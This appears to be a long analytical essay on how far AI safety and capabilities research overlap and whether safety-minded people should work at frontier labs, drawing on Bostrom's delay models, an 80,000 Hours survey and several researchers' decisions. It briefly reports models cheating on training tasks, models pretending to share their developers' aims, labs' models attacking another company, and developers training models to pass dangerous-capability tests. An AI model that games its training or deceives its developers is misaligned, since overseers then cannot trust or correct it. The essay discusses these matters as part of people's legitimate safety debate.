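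Converting a headcount into months requires a guess. Progress also depends on computing power, so each person's share is smaller than the calculation suggests. On the other hand, the respondent who spoke of double impact thinks that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for a large amount of progress, and an average is a poor guide to their contributions. Companies can measure some parts of c, such as how much computing a new training method saves, but nobody has measured s, h or g.

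### The case for acceleration

So far the model includes only the dangers of earlier AI. But about 170,000 people die every day, and advanced AI might save many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for that benefit, counting only the interests of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

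He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has probability x of killing everyone, it raises average remaining life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x can be as high as 97%. If medicine added only 20 years, x would have to be below one third.

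An engineer needs to know the value of a month's delay because she, like most people, doesn't face a choice between launching AI now and never. Suppose the risk of extinction at launch is 20% and falls as safety research continues. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies each year, so during a month's delay about 0.21% of the population die and lose their chance of a very long life. That chance was only 80%, so the expected loss is about 0.17 percentage points. Everyone also lives one more month before facing the risk, which reduces the loss to 0.16 points. A month's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.16 points.

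If u is this benefit of having AI a month sooner, a project's overall effect becomes (h − u)c − g·s. With h at 0.1 and u at 0.16, the engineer's orthogonal project has an effect of −0.0012 points, so on these assumptions her work does good even if it contributes nothing to safety.

That result depends on the assumed death rate. A constant rate of one in 40 gives people the right number of remaining years on average, but it greatly overstates how many die soon. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 5 million of the world's eight billion people die during a month's delay, which is 0.06% of the population, not the 0.21% that the constant rate implies. Using the lower figure reduces u to about 0.05 points, and the engineer's project does harm again, by 0.001 points.

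Bostrom's calculations don't always favour speed either. The table gives some of the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated without discounting the future. The first column shows the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety research removes.

| Safety progress per year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
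| 10% | No delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Someone who puts the risk at 50% and expects moderate safety progress should therefore want to wait more than nine years, even if she cares only about people alive today. People who value the near future more than the distant future should usually want to wait longer. With a discount rate of 3% a year, the best delay for a 20% risk and 10% progress rises from about eight months to 2.6 years. If life after AGI would also be much better than life now, the best delay gets shorter again.

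In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system. The best plan is then often to reach AGI quickly and pause for some months or a few years before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). This supports capabilities work only if the pause follows, and an engineer who helps reach AGI quickly may have no say in whether it does. Bostrom thinks the leading company is only a few months ahead, so it couldn't pause for long on its own. He adds that his models alone don't support any particular policy.

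By his reasoning, older people should generally want AGI sooner, because they have less time to wait. Haggstrom, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, finds the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Counting future generations makes an even bigger difference, because extinction is then a far greater loss than the deaths of people alive today, and u becomes tiny compared with h. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes this, arguing that AI systems able to destroy humanity would probably survive it and build their own civilisation. Extinction by AI would then be a terrible loss for eight billion people but wouldn't leave the universe empty. The paper adds that nobody can predict what a delay would do over billions of years. The first argument will persuade only those who expect the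 AI civilisation to be worth having. The second is harder to answer, though humanity's survival surely has a clearer connection to the distant future than most things do.

The essay's author would gladly delay AI by a year to lower the risk of extinction by ten points (0.83 points a month). The author wouldn't delay it by a decade to lower the risk by one point (0.008 points a month), because nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. (At 170,000 deaths a day, it would be about 620 million.) Both estimates of u, 0.16 and 0.05, lie between these rates. Many opponents of acceleration could accept the same terms, so the disagreement is largely about h.

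The author thinks h is very small, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through use rather than pauses. But people can learn this way only from failures they survive. The author also considers it little more than a logical possibility that models only pretend to share our aims. Anthropic trained a model on tasks it could cheat at, and the resulting misconduct is evidence of a real problem, though not of a model patiently hiding its plans.

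### A smoother path later

As Christiano argued about RLHF, faster progress now may also make later progress less abrupt. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes this argument in a list of reasons people give for not slowing down. A respondent to the 80,000 Hours survey explains it in terms of a "spending overhang", the gap between what companies spend on training large models and what they could spend. If companies close the gap now, spending will grow more slowly around the time of AGI, and the world will have longer to study and get used to near-AGI systems.

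*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives reasons to fear a sudden jump in AI capabilities. While progress is steady, a lab that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI systems begin to improve themselves and progress speeds up, the first lab to reach that point could be many effective years ahead, which gives every lab a stronger reason to race. Gradual progress would also let people see the danger in systems that already exist, and Ord thinks this could help the United States and China agree not to build superintelligence.

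Suppose the engineer's 0.02 months shrink to 0.01 by the time AGI arrives, because progress slows later. She then adds 0.001 points of risk instead of 0.002, and the world spends an extra 0.01 months with nearly general systems. Her work does good on balance if that extra time lowers the risk by more than 0.1 points a month. This is possible if safety research goes much faster at that stage.

The argument works better for spending than for invention. A company that buys more chips today has less room to scale up later. An engineer who discovers a cheaper way to train models lets companies get more for their money whenever they spend it, so she may make a later jump bigger. The respondent who described the overhang also points out that spending more on large models usually involves some invention of this kind.

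### Differential progress

In 2002 Bostrom proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, which he called differential technological development. The idea appeals to people who think a technology will come sooner or later, because the order of inventions can matter even if nobody can prevent them. A vaccine that exists before an engineered virus could save far more lives than one that comes a year after it. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a broader programme around the same idea and called it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration.

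OpenAI's wish for a higher ratio of safety progress to capability progress is a version of this idea, but a lab could raise its ratio every year with projects that each add to the risk. Suppose a lab's work as a whole has an s/c of 0.25. A new project with an s/c of 0.5 raises the lab's ratio, but if h equals g, the project still adds to the risk because it falls short of the break-even ratio of 1.

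Differential progress also requires that people can separate useful capabilities from dangerous ones. A commenter on *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* suggests speeding up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down language models. The author replies that general agents able to replace human workers would do far more for health. More money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners, because they also depended on other industries, such as large plants for liquefying helium. People fear the same agents that could build such industries, and the author thinks nobody can remove the danger without making the agents less useful.

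That claim links danger with benefit, while the entanglement in the table is between safety and capability. Even if the author is right about general agents, people can still develop vaccines or better monitoring of AI systems faster, and these protect against a dangerous technology without being part of it.

The answer also depends on the scale of the decision. The respondent who counted conference authors thinks that labs and large funders should consider how their investments favour safety over capabilities, but that the distinction is often too blurred to guide an individual's actions.

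### Judging real projects

The 80,000 Hours survey respondent who described the spending overhang thinks that looking like "capabilities" at a glance is weak evidence about whether a project is good or bad. The respondent instead asks whether the project removes a bottleneck to AGI, whether it will encourage others to invest, and how it affects the speed of progress around the time AGI arrives. The respondent also asks whether it makes models more likely to be misaligned, whether it enables new alignment research, and who will learn of the results.

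Work on a bottleneck mostly means making it cheaper to train large models with a broad understanding of the world, for example through better architectures, optimisers or chips. A method that cuts training costs for every lab has a large c if its inventor publishes it, and a smaller one if it works only on today's hardware or if others are about to find it. Training an existing model to follow instructions makes it more useful but barely improves its understanding of the world, which many people consider a main source of the danger. Using machine learning to schedule operations in a hospital hardly affects AGI.

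The respondent thinks that published work on bottlenecks is probably harmful on balance, though not obviously so, and advises against it unless it clearly helps alignment or comes with careful safeguards. This advice doesn't apply to most academic machine learning, and students needn't worry much about their projects. The questions are more useful than the label because an engineer can check the answers to some of them, such as how much computing a method saves. But answering them doesn't show how to weigh a saving in computing against a gain for alignment, and the respondent admits that the overall view is sensitive to difficult judgements.

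*When capabilities work is the safe bet* does weigh one against the other, for someone who thinks superintelligence would be safer if it came from language models. Its example is a hypothetical genius who can make any one thing 10% more or less likely than it is now. If she makes language models safer, she lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. If she instead makes language models more likely to reach superintelligence first, by advancing them, she lowers it by almost three points more. If she makes the other kinds of AI safer, as the researcher Steven Byrnes tries to do, she gains about another point.

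These results fit a 50% chance that language models get there first, with a 20% risk of catastrophe if they do and a 95% risk if they don't, which makes the overall risk 57.5%. Making language models safer lowers it to 56.5%, speeding them up lowers it to 53.75%, and making the alternatives safer lowers it to 52.75%. The arithmetic is correct, but on the post's own numbers the genius would reduce risk more by making the alternatives safer than by working on capabilities.

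The ranking also depends on the assumption that she changes everything by a tenth of its present value, which the post calls arbitrary. Under that assumption, she can move the 95% by 9.5 points but the 20% by only two. If she can instead move any of the three probabilities by two points, advancing language models lowers the risk by 1.5 points and either kind of safety work lowers it by one, so capabilities work comes first. But if language models already have an 80% chance of getting there first, making them safer lowers the risk by 1.6 points, while advancing them still lowers it by 1.5.

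The calculation ignores acceleration. If h is 0.1 points a month, the gain of 3.75 points would offset about three years of acceleration. If h is one point a month, as someone who expects a 57.5% risk might well believe, the gain would offset less than four months. Better language models might also help researchers invent the more dangerous kind of AI. None of the post's inputs was measured.

People who train safety researchers have a similar problem, because some of their students go on to capabilities jobs. In a discussion of MATS, a programme that prepares people for AI safety research, one participant gave a hypothetical example with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If MATS sent 500 people into each field, capabilities research would grow by 5% and safety research by 50%.

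A commenter from MATS then guessed that the programme would break even if it produced one typical safety researcher for about every 100 capabilities researchers, though they also thought one for every ten was reasonable. If h equals g and each field advances in proportion to its size, the break-even number is the ratio of the fields' sizes. That ratio is ten in the invented example and about 330 in the older estimate of 100,000 capabilities researchers and 300 safety researchers, so a guess of 100 isn't absurd.

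According to MATS's own career data, its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job, so the programme does good as long as one safety researcher offsets more than an eighth of the harm done by one capabilities researcher. The size of that offset is a guess, but the guess could be off by a factor of several hundred without changing the conclusion.

The conclusion is less secure if some of the jobs counted as safety work mainly advance capabilities. Another participant feared this was true of work on methods that make today's models behave but won't work on much more powerful ones. An average over alumni also misses the rare person who starts a company. Someone else argued that earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the efforts have probably been strongly harmful so far if those companies are counted. Others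 replied that the same efforts produced most of the people who now work on the danger, and that without those efforts the world would have faced it later but less prepared.

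## When should entanglement decide whether to work at a frontier lab?

For a survey published in October 2022, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risks should take jobs that make AI more capable. Eleven answered, all anonymously. Roughly speaking, four opposed such jobs by default, four thought many people should be open to them, and three said it depended on the person or the project.

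Only four of the eleven respondents said much about how far safety and capabilities overlap. One thought that a complete solution to AI safety would have to include some areas closely tied to capabilities, so people who stick to purer safety topics leave gaps. Another of the four, who asks whether a project removes a bottleneck to AGI, found the label "capabilities" nearly useless.

The other two respondents see a good deal of overlap but give opposite advice. One expects safety to benefit from fields that now look like capabilities research, such as continual learning, and points out that many people had treated interpretability as marginal a few years earlier. This respondent wants people who worry about AI to spread through the whole field. The other thinks alignment work often advances capabilities but capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and calls people who speed up AI so that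 researchers can experiment on better models "extremely irresponsible".

Their disagreement matters because spillover in each direction is relevant to a different job. Someone considering a capabilities job needs to know how much her work would contribute to safety. If safety work contributes a lot to capabilities, that is a reason to be careful about safety jobs, but it doesn't justify taking a capabilities job.

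The remaining seven respondents mostly argued about other things. One thought the skills a junior engineer learned would probably do more good than the engineer's work did harm. That respondent would probably reconsider if speeding up capabilities by a month did much more harm than a month of alignment progress did good. The ratio of that harm to that good sets a project's break-even point. The same respondent advised against jobs that involve raising money or generating excitement for a lab, because they can speed up AI a great deal and teach few skills that safety projects need.

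Another respondent worried most about value drift. An engineer might go to OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, make friends there, come to admire the systems, and end up believing that people exaggerate the danger, without hearing an argument she would have accepted at the start. The respondent would still favour taking a capabilities job to learn if the engineer kept friends who worry about AI and kept reading about the risks.

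Half the people 80,000 Hours asked didn't reply, and readers can't tell which respondents worked for a lab, though 80,000 Hours thought the answers represented the range of informed opinion reasonably well. The survey also took place before companies trained models to reason at length and before any lab's agents had attacked another company.

### What 80,000 Hours advises now

The survey informed 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which the organisation revised substantially in August 2024 and still publishes. Its verdict is "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs in alignment, interpretability, information security and governance, but advises readers to avoid most others, including training larger models, sales and human resources, unless they greatly trust the company's leaders. Its rule of thumb, which allows exceptions, is to avoid work whose primary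 effect is to speed up progress towards AI that transforms the world.

80,000 Hours' advice on working at frontier labs used to be more favourable. In May 2024, *Should you work at a leading AI company?* said that "many roles" had a high potential for reducing risk, and listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to safety standards as an advantage. The current version says "some roles" do, and that influence over a company's decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

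The original article also relied on entanglement. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, by a critic called Remmelt, quotes a passage in which 80,000 Hours called the distinction between safety and capabilities research "extremely fuzzy", admitted a rather poor record of predicting which research would help safety, and concluded that faster progress on some capabilities might reduce the risk. The current article doesn't make this argument. 80,000 Hours seems to have changed its advice mainly because of how companies, especially OpenAI, behaved, and not because anyone had measured the overlap.

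Remmelt also complained that the organisation's job board sent people straight to advertisements for product and support jobs at labs, without the warnings in the article. The head of the job board later said it would list only information security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI.

More recently, 80,000 Hours announced in *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change because AI had advanced faster than expected. Its *What should you do next?* tells people who already work at a frontier lab that their influence "may disappear soon". This advice is about using a position at a lab and doesn't settle whether someone outside should seek one.

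### People who decided differently

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, while putting at least a 10% probability on AI destroying humanity's future. He helps design the character and values that the company wants its Claude models to have. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. Labs can do some useful work better than outsiders can, such as studying the newest models and showing the public what is dangerous about them, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do it. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he concedes that this comparison should include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

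Carlsmith thinks he could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did harm overall, as long as his own work did good. He also raises an objection to his job. If a catastrophe is most likely to come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, then writing better instructions won't prevent it. He finds this fairly persuasive, but still thinks the work is worth trying.

Carlsmith thinks some people in AI safety have been too fastidious about safety work that speeds up capabilities. He treats this as a separate debate with arguments on both sides, so his decision doesn't rest on it.

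Joe Rogero gives the opposite advice. He always tells software engineers who ask him that they shouldn't work at a frontier lab, even on safety. He believes that no lab has a workable way to align systems smarter than people, and that each lab puts far more effort into making AI powerful than into making it safe. He thinks overlap makes this worse, because a lab will use any safety result that also helps capabilities. His example is RLHF, which made chatbots marketable. He adds that developers can train their models to do well on tests designed to detect dangerous abilities.

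Rogero therefore thinks safety and capabilities research are heavily entangled, but almost entirely in one direction. In terms of months gained, he thinks a safety job at a lab has a c above zero and an s close to zero. Someone could agree with him about c and still take the job because she thinks current safety research addresses the real problem. They would disagree about s, and examples of safety techniques that turned out to be useful for capabilities can't settle that disagreement.

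He recommends policy work and safety research outside the labs, at organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. Working outside a lab avoids adding to its workforce but protects less well against spillover, because a lab that adopts an outside safety method can also use it for capabilities.

Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned on 8 September 2026. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon wrote that many OpenAI staff hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he criticised the companies' safety work as inadequate to the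 pressure on it, not as fake.

The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Coxon moved from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned. The move should have mostly resolved any objection to his own contribution to capabilities, but he objected to the race itself. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish translation of his posts, includes his view that nobody should rush alignment without extraordinary confidence that there is no better course. He was hopeful about agreements between American labs, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models. He doesn't say how much safety and capabilities overlap.

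Many other employees want a slower pace but have kept their jobs. In July 2026, staff at several frontier labs signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported more than 1,100 signatories and Nolan more than 1,300. Signing and staying is consistent if an employee thinks that her resignation would slow one company slightly, while a common rule would slow them all. We would also expect it of someone who likes her job and feels uneasy about it. We can't infer from her signature which explanation is right, or what she thinks about entanglement.

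The reactions to Coxon's resignation show that agreeing about the danger does little to settle whether to work at a frontier lab. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to Fortune (2026). All three were still working at Anthropic when they made these comments.

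### Role by role

Entanglement can make a capabilities job look better and a safety job look worse. The table compares six roles for someone who thinks faster AI progress is harmful, all else being equal.

| Role | If the two kinds of work hardly overlap | If they overlap heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The clearest case for refusing | Acceptable only if the gain in safety is about as large as the gain in capability |
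| Reinforcement learning | Bad where it teaches models general skills | Good or bad depending on what the training rewards |
| Product | Mildly harmful, because revenue pays for the next model | Better where customers complain about the same faults that cause danger |
| Evaluations | Close to pure safety work | Riskier, because developers can train models to pass the tests |
| Interpretability | Close to pure safety work | Also helps people design more capable models |
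| Policy | Depends on what the company lobbies for | Depends on what the company lobbies for |

To find out whether entanglement should decide the matter, an engineer can write down the lowest and highest values of s/c she finds believable for her project and check whether the break-even ratio falls between them. Suppose the break-even ratio is 1. If she works on pretraining and puts s/c between 0 and 0.4, her project adds to the risk throughout that range, and more research on entanglement wouldn't change her decision unless it took her outside the range. If she repairs faulty training tasks and puts s/c between 0.5 and 3, her project could add to the risk or reduce it, depending on the true value. These figures are invented, and an honest range for many jobs would be wide.

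Pretraining gives a model most of its knowledge of the world. 80,000 Hours thinks training larger models on more data probably does more than any other work to bring transformative AI closer. The best safety argument for working on pretraining is that researchers need better models to study. But OpenAI and Anthropic both found plenty of safety work to do on existing models when they paused training in 2026, so a pretraining engineer who makes this argument would have to explain what researchers could do with the next model that they can't do now.

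Reinforcement learning is harder to judge. In 2024, 80,000 Hours considered work after pretraining less likely to speed up the arrival of transformative AI. That advice is outdated, since reinforcement learning now accounts for much of the progress in mathematics and programming. Models can also learn to cheat during this training. One engineer may make a model both safer and more useful by finding and repairing tasks that reward cheating, while another with the same job title may add new tasks faster than anyone can check them. Entanglement in reinforcement learning therefore has to be judged project by project.

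For product work, the overlap between safety and capabilities depends on which problems customers notice. They complain when an agent deletes their files, but they may enjoy being flattered, so the company may have less reason to fix flattery. Even if a product engineer's project is good, her work brings in money for training models, and if the company is reckless, that may be her largest effect.

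A company can limit spillover from evaluations by keeping the test questions away from the people who train its models. An evaluator's c then stays low even if safety and capabilities overlap heavily in general. Her s depends more on what the company does after a model fails a test. If nobody there will delay a release because of a bad result, a better test adds little except a better record of what went wrong.

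Interpretability has so far produced little obvious spillover into capabilities, and the best example, its contribution to the Hyena design, was modest. This may change as the field succeeds because, as Rogero points out, researchers who understood neural networks deeply could also make them more efficient. An interpretability researcher who takes this concern seriously might still accept the job, but agree with the employer in advance on which results she may withhold from the training teams. If the employer refuses to consider this, that is some evidence that it would use her work to advance capabilities.

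Entanglement hardly matters for policy jobs, because a lobbyist doesn't change what a model can do. 80,000 Hours says policy staff at labs often do useful work, but warns of a conflict of interest, since they help write rules for their own employer and its competitors. An applicant should ask whether the company has supported any rule that would cost it money. Carlsmith suspects he would push harder for some regulation than Anthropic does.

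### When the decision turns on something else

Some people think no company may expose everyone to a risk of extinction. Convergence wouldn't satisfy them, because the company would still have made the decision alone. But this principle doesn't settle whether to work at such a company. Carlsmith accepts it and still joined Anthropic, because he distinguishes what a company may do from what its employees may do to improve matters. People who reject that distinction disagree with him about complicity.

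Entanglement also doesn't matter to people who think faster AI progress is good on balance. If an engineer expects AI to save many more lives than it endangers, she can take the pretraining job even if it does nothing for safety. Someone who wants to change her mind should discuss with her how likely a catastrophe is, or how much a delay would reduce the danger.

A third group wants a careful lab to stay ahead of reckless ones. On this view, almost any job that helps the careful lab does good, including sales, even if the employee's own tasks don't make models safer. 80,000 Hours accepts that an unusually responsible company could do a great deal of good at the frontier, but warns that the argument applies only if such a company exists. The survey respondent who complained of irresponsibility rejects the argument altogether.

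Another problem with the argument is that employees of every lab can use it. Remmelt asks whether OpenAI's haste in releasing ChatGPT stopped Google from starting new AI projects. It plainly didn't stop Google from competing. Another survey respondent points out that if several teams each believe they are careful enough, the outcome depends on the team that most overestimates how careful it is.

The argument works only if a lab uses its lead for safety. A lab that is four months ahead of its rivals could spend three of them on safety and still be first. If it spends none of them for fear of losing its lead, its staff have only made the frontier move faster. An employee who relies on this argument can look at what her company gives up for safety when it is ahead. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run is some evidence in the company's favour, but it doesn't show what Anthropic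 would do if a rival were about to overtake it.

### What have employees changed?

Many people defend working at a lab on the grounds that it gives them influence. A commenter under Remmelt's post thinks it is probably good for worried people to take even capabilities jobs, because otherwise someone unworried would do the same work. Capabilities researchers may also see things that the safety team doesn't. Colleagues can dismiss a safety researcher's warnings as part of the job, but this is harder when the warning comes from the engineer who built the model.

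One of the survey's respondents thought a capabilities job would be justified if the employee, without deceiving anyone, made one major lab think it 1% less likely that another lab would betray it. A tenth of that effect might be too little, the respondent thought. Nobody could measure such an effect, but the respondent also gave more practical advice, which was that people who can't tell whether they improve relations between labs should probably stay out of capabilities research.

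The clearest display of employee power at a lab so far worked against the people who wanted to restrain its leader. In autumn 2023, OpenAI's board, which was meant to supervise the company, fired chief executive Sam Altman, accusing him of dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, which was evidently enough to overrule the board. Altman came back, and the company got a new board.

Safety staff there had less success. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, but the team reportedly never got access to it. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Futurism's *Doom and Gloom* reports that Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, also left after telling colleagues that OpenAI had turned his research group into a propaganda arm.

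Staff have had some successes. OpenAI stopped using departing employees' financial interests to make them sign agreements not to criticise the company, though only after a public outcry. 80,000 Hours says that OpenAI employees who objected to the company's political activities got meaningful clarifications and commitments. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the concerns behind the July letter, but both companies already had a strong reason to pause after the attacks by their own models. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

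Some people have had more influence after leaving. Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021 and founded Anthropic, whose policy of tying safeguards to a model's abilities seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. But Anthropic also became a strong competitor to OpenAI, so even this success is hard to evaluate.

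In these cases, employees changed contracts, policies and perhaps the timing of some training, but none shows employees persuading a lab to give up a more capable model. The public record may miss quiet successes, such as an engineer who talks her manager out of a dangerous experiment, but it also misses quiet failures. On this evidence, the hope of influencing a lab is a fair reason for a senior person, or a large group acting together, to work there, but a poor one for a new recruit. The respondent who feared value drift took a similar view, and would support a capabilities job for the sake of lobbying only if it was very senior.

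Gaining influence inside a lab can also require advancing capabilities. A respondent who was fairly relaxed about capabilities jobs advised employees to spend at least 95% of their time doing their work well, because managers listen to high performers. A pretraining engineer who followed this advice would spend most of her week advancing capabilities as fast as she could so that managers would listen to her the rest of the time. If she could gain similar standing in a security or evaluations job, she would have that influence without having to do capabilities work.

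Some people hope instead to raise the alarm from inside a lab. Rogero doubts this will work, because labs will probably share the most alarming information only with senior staff, and a known whistleblower rarely gets a second chance. He also expects the evidence to be too ambiguous to convince outsiders. But a journalist quoted in another Fortune article (2026) pointed out that Coxon revealed no secret information or specific wrongdoing when he resigned, yet more than 100 million people saw his posts. An insider can apparently get attention without revealing secrets, though that attention doesn't necessarily change policy.

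### Money and colleagues

If safety and capabilities go together, people who earn a living by building AI needn't feel that they are doing harm. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have denied any inherent conflict between the two, arguing that more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better. Yet *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Both statements can be true, but a company preparing to sell shares to the public has a reason to prefer the claim that there is no inherent conflict.

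People who have condemned the labs have the opposite temptation, to believe that entanglement is low or that spillover only ever helps capabilities. If capabilities work instead turned out to make AI much safer, someone who had given up a career over it would have made a painful mistake, and someone who had told others to give up theirs would have misled them.

A link between jobs and beliefs doesn't prove bias, though. People who think capabilities work helps safety are more likely to apply to a lab, and people who doubt it are more likely to leave, so we would find the same pattern even if everyone reasoned perfectly. A change of view after someone takes the job is better evidence of bias, especially if she can't say what evidence changed her mind. The survey respondent who favoured lab jobs for junior engineers had noticed that people at labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment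 will be fairly easy, and put much of this down to wishful thinking and conformity.

A person's financial incentives can conflict. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any of his equity, or ownership share, in the company, so it is hard to accuse him of talking up its value. But he still holds equity in OpenAI, a competitor, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Those shares are a poor explanation of what he did, since he criticised both companies and called for a slower pace.

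Advisers have interests as well. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers should know about this connection, though it doesn't make the advice wrong, and the advice became less favourable to lab jobs over time.

Commenters on Carlsmith's announcement that he was joining Anthropic argued at length about equity. One asked why he was comfortable accepting it, since he might one day have to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe, and would lose a large sum by saying so. An Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affected his own decisions, and that he couldn't recall ever thinking about it when he argued for something that would cost the company money. Another participant pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing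 a bias is weak evidence of not having one.

The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. He thought equity influenced him much less than his friends, his status, and the pleasure of knowing things that others don't. Someone else accepted this but concluded that lab employees should both refuse equity and have a plan for resisting their colleagues' opinions. That seems right, because refusing equity would remove one source of bias even if larger ones remained.

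Another participant thought that owning shares makes an employee more convincing inside the company when she argues for a costly safety measure, because she will lose money along with everyone else. But it makes her less convincing to the public, who can't easily tell what is in a lab's interest and may suspect any shareholder.

Some Anthropic employees have pledged part of their equity to charity, and the company matches such gifts. According to one of them, relatively early employees get a three-to-one match on up to half their equity. Employees who pledge are less selfish, but they still have a stake in the share price. Suppose an employee has shares worth $2 million and pledges half, and the company matches her gift three to one in shares. Charities then expect shares worth $4 million. If a long pause in training halves the share price, she loses $500,000 and the charities lose $2 million,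 a loss that a generous person might find harder to accept than her own.

Carlsmith replied that the conflict of interest was real. It can cloud a person's judgement, and what is best for a shareholder can be bad for the world. He decided to accept the equity for now and to reconsider if his influence or the situation changed. His reasons were partly charitable and partly personal, such as security, helping his family, and the freedom to pay for his own projects later. He also said that asking only safety staff to refuse equity could leave them earning much less than capabilities staff, so fewer talented people would choose safety.

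### Reasons and rationalisations

Nobody can read an engineer's motives reliably, including the engineer, but the way she uses the entanglement argument gives some clues.

If a researcher's real reason for working at a frontier lab is that her work could make AI safer, she can usually say specifically how. For example, she might be fixing training tasks that taught the lab's last model to cheat, and a colleague can check whether that made the AI safer. Saying that safety and capabilities are inseparable is too general, because it would justify every job at the lab, even selling subscriptions. If she believes the overlap justifies her job, there should be other jobs it doesn't justify, and she should be prepared to turn one down even if it pays better.

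She can also imagine hearing the argument from an engineer at the lab she trusts least. If it would sound like an excuse from that engineer, she needs to say what is different about her own project or company. The difference might be that her company publishes its safety results or has delayed a release, or it might only be that she knows and likes the people.

It helps to decide in advance what would change her mind. Before joining, she could write down that she will leave if the company moves her from safety work to pretraining, or if it ignores a failed safety test, and give the note to a friend who doesn't work in AI. Carlsmith did something like this when he said publicly that he would treat losing the freedom to write as a strong reason to leave. He also thought there might come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own. Readers were right to ask him what would show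 that the time had come, because it is easy to put off acting on a condition that nobody can recognise.

Critics of the labs should meet a similar standard. If a critic dismisses every safety technique with commercial uses as capabilities work, and every one without them as irrelevant to real models, then no lab research can count as useful safety work. Rogero avoids this by crediting labs with landmark research on models that pretend to share their developers' aims, and with a significant part of the world's interpretability research. He argues that this work is too little and too late, a claim that a lab researcher can answer with results.

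Finally, a reason that could lead her to resign is of little use if she can't act on it. 80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep their savings and some of their friends outside the company, and to constantly ask themselves whether they could still leave. An engineer who needs next year's shares to pay her mortgage will find it harder to notice that her project no longer improves safety.
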